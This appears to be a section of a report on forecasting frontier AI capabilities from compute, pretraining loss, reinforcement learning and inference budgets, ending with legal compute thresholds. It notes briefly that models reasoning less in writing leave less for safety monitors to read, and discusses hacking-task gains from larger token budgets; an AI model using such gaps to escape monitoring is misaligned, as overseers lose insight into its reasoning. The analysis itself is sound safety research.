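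1. The model makes 16 attempts at each of 48 problems.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The program subtracts the problem's average reward from the reward of each attempt.
4. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive result more probable, and the tokens in attempts with a negative result less probable.

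Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Nobody has to write example reasoning for the model to copy. If chains of reasoning in which the model double-checks a result or goes back to an earlier step lead to right answers more often, training makes them more common.

Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's performance. In a 2025 article written with Google DeepMind's policy writers, Epoch AI gives the example of R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which scored 10% on a 2024 mathematics competition when reinforcement learning began and 71% after 8,000 training steps.

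If all 16 attempts fail, the average reward is 0, every attempt counts as 0, and the model learns nothing from that problem. The chance of getting at least one success depends strongly on how good the model already is:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 56% |
| 20% | 97% |

Reinforcement learning of this kind therefore needs a starting model that occasionally solves some of the problems. The model can still learn to solve harder problems, because practice on the easier ones may raise its success rate on the rest.

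After training, users can get better results without changing the model's parameters by using more inference compute. They can let the model reason for longer, or have it make several attempts and choose the best.

### Equal losses, unequal scores

Pretraining loss does not reflect improvements from reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning begins and without letting the model write out its reasoning. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that OpenAI says chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its steps, does not reduce the model's perplexity.

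The clearest evidence comes from the figures that Kaplan published in December 2026, which 机器之心 reports in detail. The scores are on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Developer | Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI | o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
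| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The losses are comparable only within each company. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3. Scores rose 10.5 points across Anthropic's three Sonnet models with no visible change in loss. Most of that gain came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Claude model that could reason at length before answering.

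Anthropic's choice of benchmarks for its index does not seem to explain the result. On the public version of the index, Epoch AI scores o1 at 142.67 and o3 at 147.06, both close to Anthropic's figures. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in their public configurations and its own models in their best internal ones. This makes comparisons between the two companies' models less fair, but it should matter less for comparisons between models from the same company.

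Epoch AI had guessed in 2025 that OpenAI made o1 from GPT-4o. The two models' equal losses fit that guess. If it is right, comparing them is close to a controlled experiment, because they have the same base model but different post-training.

The table also shows that pretraining loss still matters. Neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5, which had the lower loss, scored 10 points higher. Better post-training on the older base model raised the score about twice as much.

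Mowshowitz draws a similar conclusion from OpenAI's whole loss record. The base models behind GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, apart from GPT-4.5, to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. He may be slightly overstating this, because the tokenizer change described earlier could hide some of the improvement in pretraining.

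### Gains expressed as training compute

Researchers were trying to measure the value of post-training before reasoning models existed. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, asked how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain:

Compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

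C is the training compute of the model that uses the new technique, and C′ is the compute that a model without the technique would need to match its score. For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On tests of facts, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which used about 20 times as much training compute. The gain on those tests, C′/C, was therefore more than 20.

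These are some of the other estimates:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original compute | Inference compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to work step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Generating 100 solutions and submitting the one a trained checker rates highest | More than 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
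| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text, then taking a majority vote among many answers | More than 2,000 on two mathematics tests, more than 6 on two science tests | 10% | More than 64 times for mathematics, 16 times for science |
| Fine-tuning on human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | More than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

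Davidson and colleagues estimated these figures from other researchers' results and did no experiments of their own. They have little confidence in any single estimate, but think the estimates together give a fair picture. Many of the estimates are minimums, because a paper may show only that a small improved model beat some larger one.

The largest compute-equivalent gains also reflect the choice of test. If ten times the training compute adds only 5 points to a score, a technique that adds 15 points has a compute-equivalent gain of 1,000. Such a figure may mean that the technique is very powerful, or that ordinary scaling does little for that task. Davidson and colleagues point out that a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make a technique as useful overall as five times the training compute, since extra pretraining usually helps with many tasks at once.

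The same conversion gives a rough estimate of how much extra training compute would match the gain from reasoning training. In Ho and colleagues' work on the capabilities index, ten times the training compute raised scores by about 0.39 of their units, or about 11 points on Epoch AI's scale. If points on Anthropic's index are about the same size, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 correspond to roughly 85 times the compute. The multiple could be anywhere from 40 to 500, because compute raised scores by very different amounts in the model families that Ho and colleagues used.

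Training a leading model from scratch takes an enormous budget, but Davidson and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning one often costs less than 1% as much. This cost difference matters more for safety than any single number, because many more people can improve a model after its release than could have made it, and they may do so in ways its developer did not test.

### How much compute goes into reasoning training

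Training the first reasoning models took little compute compared with pretraining their base models. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training for o1 probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. It compared GPT-4o with o1-high, which is o1 set to reason for longer. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 48% to 77%. On the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, it rose from 50% to 95%.

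Spending that compute on more pretraining would have lowered the loss very little. With the scaling exponent of 0.178 from earlier in this report, 10% more compute lowers the reducible part of the loss by about 1.7%.

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Khatri and colleagues also report that reasoning training compute increased more than tenfold from o1 to o3. Growth at that rate could not last, because no company's supply of chips was growing that fast. If reasoning training starts at 10% of pretraining compute, one tenfold increase makes it equal to the whole pretraining run, and a second makes it ten times as large.

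Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year with reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Reasoning models improved faster than the old trend partly because reasoning training was effective and had previously used very little compute, so developers could scale it up very quickly. Once reasoning training takes a large share of the compute budget, it can grow only about as fast as the budget itself. A trend fitted to the first year or two of reasoning models could therefore be too steep, unless better methods or better base models make up the difference.

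Outsiders have trouble estimating how much compute reinforcement learning uses relative to pretraining. For R1-Zero, Khatri and colleagues put the figure at 3.75%, while Epoch AI puts it at a fifth. R1-Zero is one of the better-documented reasoning models, so estimates for models from more secretive companies are likely to be less reliable.

Some of the relevant compute also falls outside the training run. In distillation, a small model learns to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance but took only 3% as much compute to train. Developers also train separate models to grade answers, and use existing models to write training material. For Microsoft's phi-4, writing this material took compute equal to about a quarter of the pretraining budget. Two models with the same official training compute can therefore have benefited from very different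 amounts of it. (What that means for laws based on training compute is a matter for a later section.)

### Extrapolating a reinforcement-learning run

If reinforcement learning follows a regular curve of its own, a developer could restore some of the lost predictability by adding a second forecast to the one for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test this, a GPU-hour being one chip running for one hour. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

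R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of problems the model solves after C GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling R approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steeply R rises.

The ceiling matters because a recipe that is ahead early may end up behind. In this invented example, both recipes start at 20% and have a B of 2. The fast recipe has a ceiling of 52% and makes half of its total gain in 2,500 GPU-hours, while the slow one has a ceiling of 61% and takes 5,000 to make half of its gain.

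| GPU-hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 36% | 28% |
| 5,000 | 46% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 53% |
| 20,000 | 52% | 59% |
| 100,000 | 52% | 61% |

A developer who compared the scores at 5,000 hours would choose the wrong recipe. Fitting the curve to both runs could reveal the difference in their ceilings before the scores cross.

In one experiment, Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by using more precise arithmetic in the last layer of the network. Other changes, such as the order of the problems, mostly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling. The effects also depended on the rest of the recipe. Once the researchers had combined all the best choices, going back to less precise arithmetic made little difference to a model with 8 billion parameters.

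In their main test, they trained this 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and held out 1,000 for evaluation. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and continued training to 100,000. The later results closely followed the curve. For a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated to 45,000, and the curve again matched the later results well. When they repeated a smaller run three times, the estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02 in either direction.

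This restores some predictability, but much less than developers have for pretraining. OpenAI extrapolated 10,000-fold in compute to forecast GPT-4's loss. Khatri and colleagues extrapolated only two- or threefold, from the earlier part of the same run, so developers can make this kind of forecast only once a large run is well under way. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimated in 2025, developers would double the compute for reasoning training in four to seven weeks, so a twofold extrapolation gives little warning.

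Such forecasts also work only for training recipes that remain stable, and some of the variants Khatri and colleagues tried broke down after about 4,000 GPU-hours. The held-out problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. With small batches, meaning fewer problems in each round, the score on held-out problems kept rising while scores on other tests stopped improving. A forecast could therefore predict the held-out score correctly and still be wrong about the ability people care about. However, models trained with their recommended recipe also kept improving on a separate mathematics competition.

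*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler one, in which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fit the training data almost perfectly and gave reliable forecasts of mathematics and average scores up to twice the compute. Forecasts for coding and planning were less consistent because training on these tasks was noisier. This is a problem for safety because hacking and AI research depend more on coding and planning than on competition mathematics.

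The choice of curve matters more the further ahead the prediction extends. In the invented example, the slow recipe gained 12 points between 5,000 and 10,000 GPU-hours. If it gained another 12 points with every doubling of GPU-hours, it would reach 77% at 40,000, whereas the S-shaped curve gives 60%. The flattening that would show which curve is right usually appears only late in training, after most researchers have run out of compute.

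### More computation on each task

The trained model's score still depends on how much computation it may use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied this in *More compute, more capability*. It gave AI agents increasing budgets of tokens per task, instead of testing each model once with a fixed limit, and found large gains in several areas:

| Tasks | Change in budget per task | Result |
|---|---|---|
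| Hacking tasks, best current models | 2.5 million to 50 million tokens | Time horizon rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours |
| Hacking tasks, one recent model | 2.5 million to 50 million tokens | Time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours |
| Two software engineering benchmarks | 1 million to 10 million tokens | Performance rose by about 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (difficult academic questions) | 1 million to 5 million tokens | Performance rose by about 22% |
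| HealthBench (medical conversations) | Above the usual budget | No further improvement |

Here the time horizon is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, instead of METR's 50%. For the best models, a budget per task 20 times as large gave a time horizon seven times as long. At the smaller budget, time horizons double every 4.7 months, so a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months. Someone using the larger budget could therefore have an ability about a year before a test with the smaller budget would show it.

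An agent can use a larger budget to make several separate attempts, or to work longer on one attempt, exploring and correcting its mistakes. Separate attempts help if somebody can tell which one succeeded. The result of a longer attempt is harder to predict, because the chance of success changes as the work goes on.

A low token limit affects long tasks most. For 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed with the time a person would take. The tokens needed rose roughly as the human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task ten times as long needed about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. AISI also gives rough amounts of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These are best taken as a loose guide, because going from a minute to an hour raises them about 1,000-fold, while the fitted relation allows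 at most a 60-fold rise.

One of AISI's simulated attacks, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could complete the attack with more. About 8% of AISI's smaller hacking tasks also needed at least 10 million tokens.

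Newer models gain more from a large token budget than older ones do, so the budget also affects how fast progress appears. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Time horizons would therefore grow about 17-fold per year at the larger budget, compared with roughly sixfold at the smaller one. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task collection.

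Extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, which is usually easier in hacking than in laboratory work. The flat scores on HealthBench are consistent with this, although HealthBench tests medical conversations, which are a poor substitute for laboratory advice. Longer reasoning may therefore speed up the arrival of dangerous hacking abilities more than dangerous biological ones.

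### Is recent progress mostly paid for at run time?

Toby Ord argued in 2025 that most of the gain from the new reasoning models came from letting them produce much longer answers, and less from better reasoning within the same length. A company pays for training once, but longer reasoning costs money every time someone uses the model. If Ord is right, progress should slow when longer answers become too expensive, and fewer people could afford to use a dangerous ability when it first appears.

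The main argument against extending this to all recent progress is that models have improved quickly even under a fixed token limit. AISI's estimate of a doubling every 4.7 months comes from tests in which every model had the same limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Newer models also complete some tasks with fewer tokens than older ones needed. If using more tokens per task were the main cause of progress, the trend at a fixed limit should be much flatter.

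That evidence is good but not conclusive, because the token limit is a maximum and newer models may use more of it than older ones, which sometimes stop early. Tokens from a larger model also usually cost more. The two arguments are also partly about different things. Ord's argument mainly concerns the change from ordinary models to reasoning models, when answers suddenly became much longer, while AISI's trend starts in late 2024 and mostly compares reasoning models with one another. Longer answers could explain much of the initial jump, and better training could explain more of the progress since then.

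AISI's results also make it hard to separate the effects of training and token budget completely. Newer models learned in training to make good use of 50 million tokens, but the benefit appears only when they are given those tokens. It makes little sense to divide credit for a 14-hour time horizon between the two, because the model would not have it if either were missing.

What a model can do therefore depends on its token budget. A model that cannot carry out a 14-hour attack with 2.5 million tokens might be able to with 50 million. As the price of a token falls, more people can afford the larger budget, so an existing model can become more dangerous in practice without any new training. AISI wants evaluators to report how scores change with budget, and to keep raising the budget until scores stop improving. It is also working on ways to predict scores at large budgets from runs with smaller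 ones, but has not yet published a method.

### Does a better base model still predict what post-training can reach?

Pachocki describes most other methods as ways of harnessing intelligence that comes from pretraining. Kaplan is more cautious about what loss can predict. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as writing that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound." A low loss suggests that a model will be at least fairly capable, but later training may make it much more capable.

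Anthropic's figures for 2026 support both views to some extent:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A straight line fits these seven models well. The score rises by about 5.6 points for each 0.01 reduction in loss, and no model is more than 2.6 points from the line. For models that one company trained within a few months, the loss predicts the final score well, even after heavy reinforcement learning.

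But the line does not fit earlier models. Extended back to a loss of 0.279, it gives a score of about 155, while the three Sonnet models with that loss scored between 130 and 140.5. The true relation may be curved, so the extension is only suggestive. Still, the Sonnet models' scores differ by up to 10.5 points at the same loss, which shows that better post-training can raise the whole line. A forecaster who used the Sonnet models to predict a later model's score from its loss would probably have guessed too low.

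Even in 2026, the good fit may exaggerate the importance of the base model. Loss and post-training were both improving over those months, so a straight line can't separate their effects. The internal model from August had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scored 3.6 points lower. It also scored slightly below Opus 5.5, which had a higher loss.

Reinforcement-learning experiments give a more direct reason to expect better base models to reach higher performance. Khatri and colleagues applied their recipe to both the 8-billion-parameter model and the much larger Scout. Scout had a far higher performance ceiling, and it passed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. This would make sense if a stronger model can at least occasionally solve more of the training problems, and so has more to learn from. Davidson and colleagues had similarly noticed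 that older techniques often worked only once a model was large enough.

However, Scout and the smaller model also differ in design, and one pair of models is not enough to establish a curve. Small models can also sometimes catch up with larger ones. Khatri and colleagues cite earlier work, ProRL, in which long reinforcement learning let a model with 1.5 billion parameters rival larger ones on some benchmarks and find solutions that seemed beyond the original model. If such results are common, the base model's occasional successes don't set a firm limit on what reinforcement learning can produce.

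A strong base model may also remain underused for a while. Epoch AI has examined why OpenAI put so much post-training into smaller models rather than GPT-4.5. Post-training a large new model takes a lot of testing, compute and carefully made data, and OpenAI was under pressure to release something quickly. GPT-4.5's low loss may have accurately reflected its potential, but the released model's score did not show how well a reasoning version could have performed. Anyone assessing the danger of a base model has to consider what others could later build from it, especially if its parameters are published or stolen.

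Lower loss may also reduce how much a model needs to reason in writing, which a final score only partly shows. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI found models with lower loss could complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Such a model needs less inference compute for the same task, so more people can afford to use the ability. It also leaves less written reasoning for a safety monitor to read.

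None of this lets us predict which abilities will appear at a given loss. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI says its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and people should expect further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected, in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI linked the mathematics to 0.76 after seeing the results, and its new forecast is too vague for readers to tell whether the next abilities will be in mathematics, hacking or biology.

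A better test would take several base models with different losses, give each the same type and amount of reinforcement learning, and measure hazardous abilities at several inference budgets. If results from the weaker base models predicted those from the strongest, loss would be a useful early warning even for reasoning models. Khatri and colleagues say the natural next step for research is a single scaling law that covers pretraining compute, model size and reinforcement-learning data.

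## How does a curve become a date?

A forecaster turns a compute requirement into a date by estimating when developers will reach that much effective compute. The calculation is simple, but the date can be wrong by years because nobody knows precisely how much compute a dangerous capability requires, and methods have improved much faster than some forecasters assumed.

### From a multiple to a waiting time

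Suppose an ability needs R times the effective compute of the best current model. Training compute grows g-fold each year, and better methods make it a times as efficient each year. Then

Wait in years = ln R / ln(g × a)

Take R = 100, with fourfold growth in compute and sixfold growth in efficiency, the rates from earlier sections. Effective compute grows 24-fold a year, so the wait is 4.61/3.18, or 1.45 years. The table changes one input at a time, for this ability and for a distant one that needs a billion times the effective compute:

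| Assumption | Wait for 100 times | Wait for a billion times |
|---|---|---|
| Compute grows 4-fold, efficiency 6-fold | 17 months | 6.5 years |
| Compute grows 3.4-fold | 18 months | 6.9 years |
| Compute grows 6.3-fold | 15 months | 5.7 years |
| Efficiency grows 3-fold | 22 months | 8.3 years |
| Efficiency does not grow | 40 months | 15 years |
| Efficiency grows 50-fold | 10 months | 3.9 years |
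| The requirement was ten times too low | 26 months | 7.2 years |

Growth in compute is the least uncertain of these inputs. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite growth of four- to fivefold a year for leading training runs. For all AI computing together, they found two estimates, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, and even that spread moves the nearer date by only three months. Ho and colleagues' data are consistent with efficiency gains from none to fiftyfold, and that range moves the date by two and a half years.

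If the compute requirement is set ten times too low, correcting it adds about nine months to the wait, however distant the ability is. An error in a growth rate changes the wait in proportion to its length. Halving the efficiency gain from sixfold to threefold lengthens the wait by 28%, which is five months in the near case and almost two years in the distant one. The two errors add the same delay when the ability needs about 4,000 times the current effective compute. Below that, the requirement is probably the bigger problem for hazardous abilities, since it could easily be wrong by more than a factor of ten. Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning method predicted abilities at most about four times the compute ahead, so a claim that some ability needs 100 times more compute goes well beyond what anyone has tested.

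The formula also gives the date when a developer could train the model, and training, testing and release take further months.

### A forecast that got the growth rate wrong

Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, published the best-known forecast of this kind in 2020. In her Biological Anchors report, she estimated how much compute human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and then when developers would have that much. Her median date was in the early 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses why that date now seems too late.

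Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly close. Her main error was in algorithms. She expected their efficiency to grow about 1.3-fold a year, but the later estimate was threefold. She had relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which implies growth of about 1.7-fold a year, and had deliberately assumed a slower rate. Overall, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

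When John Crox put the newer growth rates into a 2023 version of the model by Tom Davidson, the date moved from 2043 to 2030. The essay could compare 2030 only with what people currently expect, so the result isn't yet a success for the method. The change does show how much one neglected input can matter. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component.

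### The Direct Approach

Most forecasters get the compute requirement from a trend in test scores or from a comparison such as Cotra's. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) tried to derive it from pretraining loss. Epoch AI, which published the work, calls this the Direct Approach.

One method starts with a judge who reads a text one token at a time and must decide whether a human expert or a model wrote it. The better the model imitates the expert, the more text the judge needs. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to tell a chess program's play from another grandmaster's, the program must be about as good as a grandmaster, because most games end sooner. Similarly, a model whose writing passes for a scientist's over the length of a whole paper should be able to do the writing such a paper requires.

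The loss determines how long the judge needs. A perfect predictor of human text would still have the irreducible loss E, and the model has a higher loss, L. For each token of human writing, an ideal judge compares the probability that a human would write it with the probability that the model would. On average this moves the logarithm of the odds by L − E. If the judge stops at odds of 10 to 1, the expected number of tokens is

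T ≈ s × ln 10 / (L − E)

Here s is the slowdown factor, which is 1 for an ideal judge and higher for a human, who misses much of the evidence.

Liu (2024), in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*, works this through with the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 and a slowdown of 10. The first row is roughly GPT-4:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor (nats per token) | Tokens before detection |
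|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²⁵ | 0.14 | 170 |
| 2 × 10²⁷ | 0.07 | 340 |
| 2 × 10²⁹ | 0.03 | 700 |
| 4 × 10³⁴ | 0.005 | 4,600 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute roughly doubles the length. The last row is about the length of a scientific paper and takes two billion times GPT-4's compute. Assuming 2023 prices and methods, Liu puts the cost at 200 years of world economic output and concludes that the first human-level AI will not be a scaled-up GPT. But if effective compute grows 24-fold a year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, developers will reach that amount around the end of 2029.

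Barnett reached a similar figure by judgement. His central estimate in *A proposed method for forecasting TAI* was that training transformative AI (TAI) would take 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 methods, with a hard upper bound of about 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Transformative AI means AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Barnett also thought the method he proposed would most likely turn out to be useless for forecasting TAI.

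### How far the inputs move the answer

The steep relation between compute and length magnifies every uncertainty. These are the results of changing one of Liu's assumptions at a time, with effective compute still growing 24-fold a year:

| Assumption | Requirement, as a multiple of GPT-4's compute | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Liu's original figures | 2 billion | End of 2029 |
| Corrected scaling-law constants | 7 million | Early 2028 |
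| A slowdown of 53 instead of 10 | 40,000 | Mid-2026 |

Besiroglu helped find the corrected constants a year after he co-wrote the Direct Approach. The slowdown of 53 is the median in Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* and comes from a poll of Epoch's own staff. Liu estimated 5 to 14 from an online game in which people chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was human. The theory requires a judge who is a trained expert with plenty of time, and neither estimate describes one.

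The required length is just as uncertain. Epoch AI's 80% range runs from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which corresponds to about 13 orders of magnitude in compute. Epoch AI simulated many combinations of inputs and got a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084. It presented these dates as what past trends imply, not as its overall view.

The predicted date also depends on growth rates. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar kept an earlier version of Epoch AI's requirement but replaced Epoch AI's growth rates with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. The median date moved from 2036 to 2052 with the experts' forecasts, and to 2065 with forecasts from superforecasters, who have a strong record of prediction. Growth in spending made the most difference, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Epoch AI had assumed that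 spending would rise by 34 to 91% a year, while the superforecasters predicted 6 to 11%.

### Objections to the Direct Approach

A model can be very good at something without resembling a human, as in Barnett and Besiroglu's example of a Go program that plays superbly but in a recognisably inhuman way. They therefore present their figure as an upper bound on the compute needed, but someone preparing for a dangerous ability needs to know how early it could arrive. The bound may also be very loose. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. With four years of sixfold annual gains, that is equivalent to at most about 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2022 terms, which is below Barnett's central range. Yet one of the company's models that year could handle software tasks that take people 16 hours.

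A model that can imitate a paper's text also may not be able to do the work behind it. Barnett argues that only a process that includes sound experiments can produce a really high-quality paper. This is reasonable if the judge can check the results, but a judge who sees only the text might accept invented data. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, notes that a model's output might be nearly perfect most of the time but occasionally contain an obvious mistake, and that an average over tokens doesn't distinguish this from many slight flaws. The occasional obvious mistake is worse for a project in which every step must succeed.

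The floor, E, is another weak point. Researchers can't observe it and have to infer it by extending a fitted curve, so Sempere calls it a "dangling parameter". If GPT-4's loss stayed the same but the floor were 0.05 nats higher, the detection length would rise from 170 to about 270 tokens, the same increase that 20 times the compute would produce. Liu converted the published floor to 0.54 bits per character and compared it with other estimates of the unpredictability of English, which cluster around 0.8, though most of those are upper limits and they come from different texts. A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, the LessWrong copy of Barnett's post, objects that the fitted floor describes one network design trained in one way on one dataset, and isn't necessarily connected to human ability.

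The method also leaves out post-training, so it would give GPT-4o and o3 almost the same detection length. Reinforcement learning rewards success on a task whether or not the solution looks human. Leaving out post-training may now be the method's most damaging flaw, because developers no longer rely on imitation alone to improve their models.

### Task length as a function of compute

Unlike pretraining loss, METR's 50% time horizon reflects post-training. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months while developers' compute also grew exponentially. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how slower compute growth would affect the horizon.

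They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute, and that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. If the horizon and compute have both grown at steady rates, it follows that

Horizon ∝ (A × C)^γ

C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the algorithms and γ is a constant, estimated at 0.454. Ten times the effective compute therefore makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. Slower growth in C also slows improvement in A, so if compute doubled each year instead of quadrupling, the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

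To check the formula, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in the horizon within each group of results, and 95% after they corrected for how each developer divided compute between parameters and text. They don't consider the result decisive, because it covers only two families and the gains seemed to level off among the largest models.

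They then applied OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. Models would then reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The delay is longer for harder targets because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If the gains from compute are levelling off, the delays grow further. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that a slowdown is plausible because bigger projects take longer to build and investors may want to see returns from one expansion before paying for the next.

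The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that compute limits research. This excludes the possibility of AI researchers speeding up progress without more chips, which is one of the dangers people want to forecast. Recent data also fit the steady-growth assumption poorly. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's later update, reports that the time horizon of recent models doubles about every 3.5 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. In the formula, doubling the horizon's growth rate requires compute to grow 16-fold a year instead of fourfold, well above Kumar and Manning's estimates. The rapid growth of reinforcement learning from a small base could explain some of the difference. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has also fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026, so the change may not be confined to post-training.

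METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) warned that long forecasts depend much more on the doubling time than on the starting point. In its example, OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, and with a doubling every 218 days, month-long tasks were 4.8 years away. At that rate, a 16-hour horizon would have taken nearly three years, but Claude Mythos Preview reached at least that after 16 months. If METR's measurement of o1's horizon had been off by a factor of two, the forecast would have moved by only seven months.

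### What a forecast should state

A defensible forecast gives a range. Suppose a developer thinks that an ability needs 10 to 1,000 times today's effective compute, and that effective compute will grow 12- to 24-fold a year. The wait is then between 9 and 33 months. This range comes from combining the extreme values of the inputs, so it has no stated probability. To estimate one, the developer has to give each input a distribution and simulate the results, as Epoch AI did. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for algorithmic efficiency and the fall in compute prices.

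A forecaster also has to specify the training recipe, the elicitation method and the run-time budget. A change in the recipe can alter both the requirement and the growth rate. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests, a run-time budget 20 times as large improved results about as much as a year of progress. Epoch AI notes that longer reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and larger inference budgets all arrived within a few months of each other, so a trend fitted across that period mixes their effects.

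A complete forecast might therefore read: "With the current pretraining recipe, the same reinforcement learning and tools, and 50 million tokens per attempt, our agents will complete half of this set of hacking tasks in 9 to 33 months." If a necessary safeguard takes seven months to build, the developer has two months to spare at the early end of that range. A developer who planned around the middle of the range would expect to have more than a year to spare.

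## Can a compute or loss figure serve as a risk threshold?

A compute or loss figure is a reasonable way to choose which models to test, but it cannot show that a model is dangerous. Lawmakers have mostly used compute to choose models for testing, but they set fixed thresholds, and developers have since learned to build leading models with less compute than the higher of those thresholds. Unlike compute, pretraining loss reflects better pretraining methods, so OpenAI has proposed basing a limit on it, but it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning and is easier to manipulate than compute.

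### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What counts towards it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | Pretraining, generating synthetic data, fine-tuning and other work to improve the model before release | In force |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | The original run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Same as California | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
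| US executive order of 2023 | More than 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Not specified | Rescinded in January 2025 |

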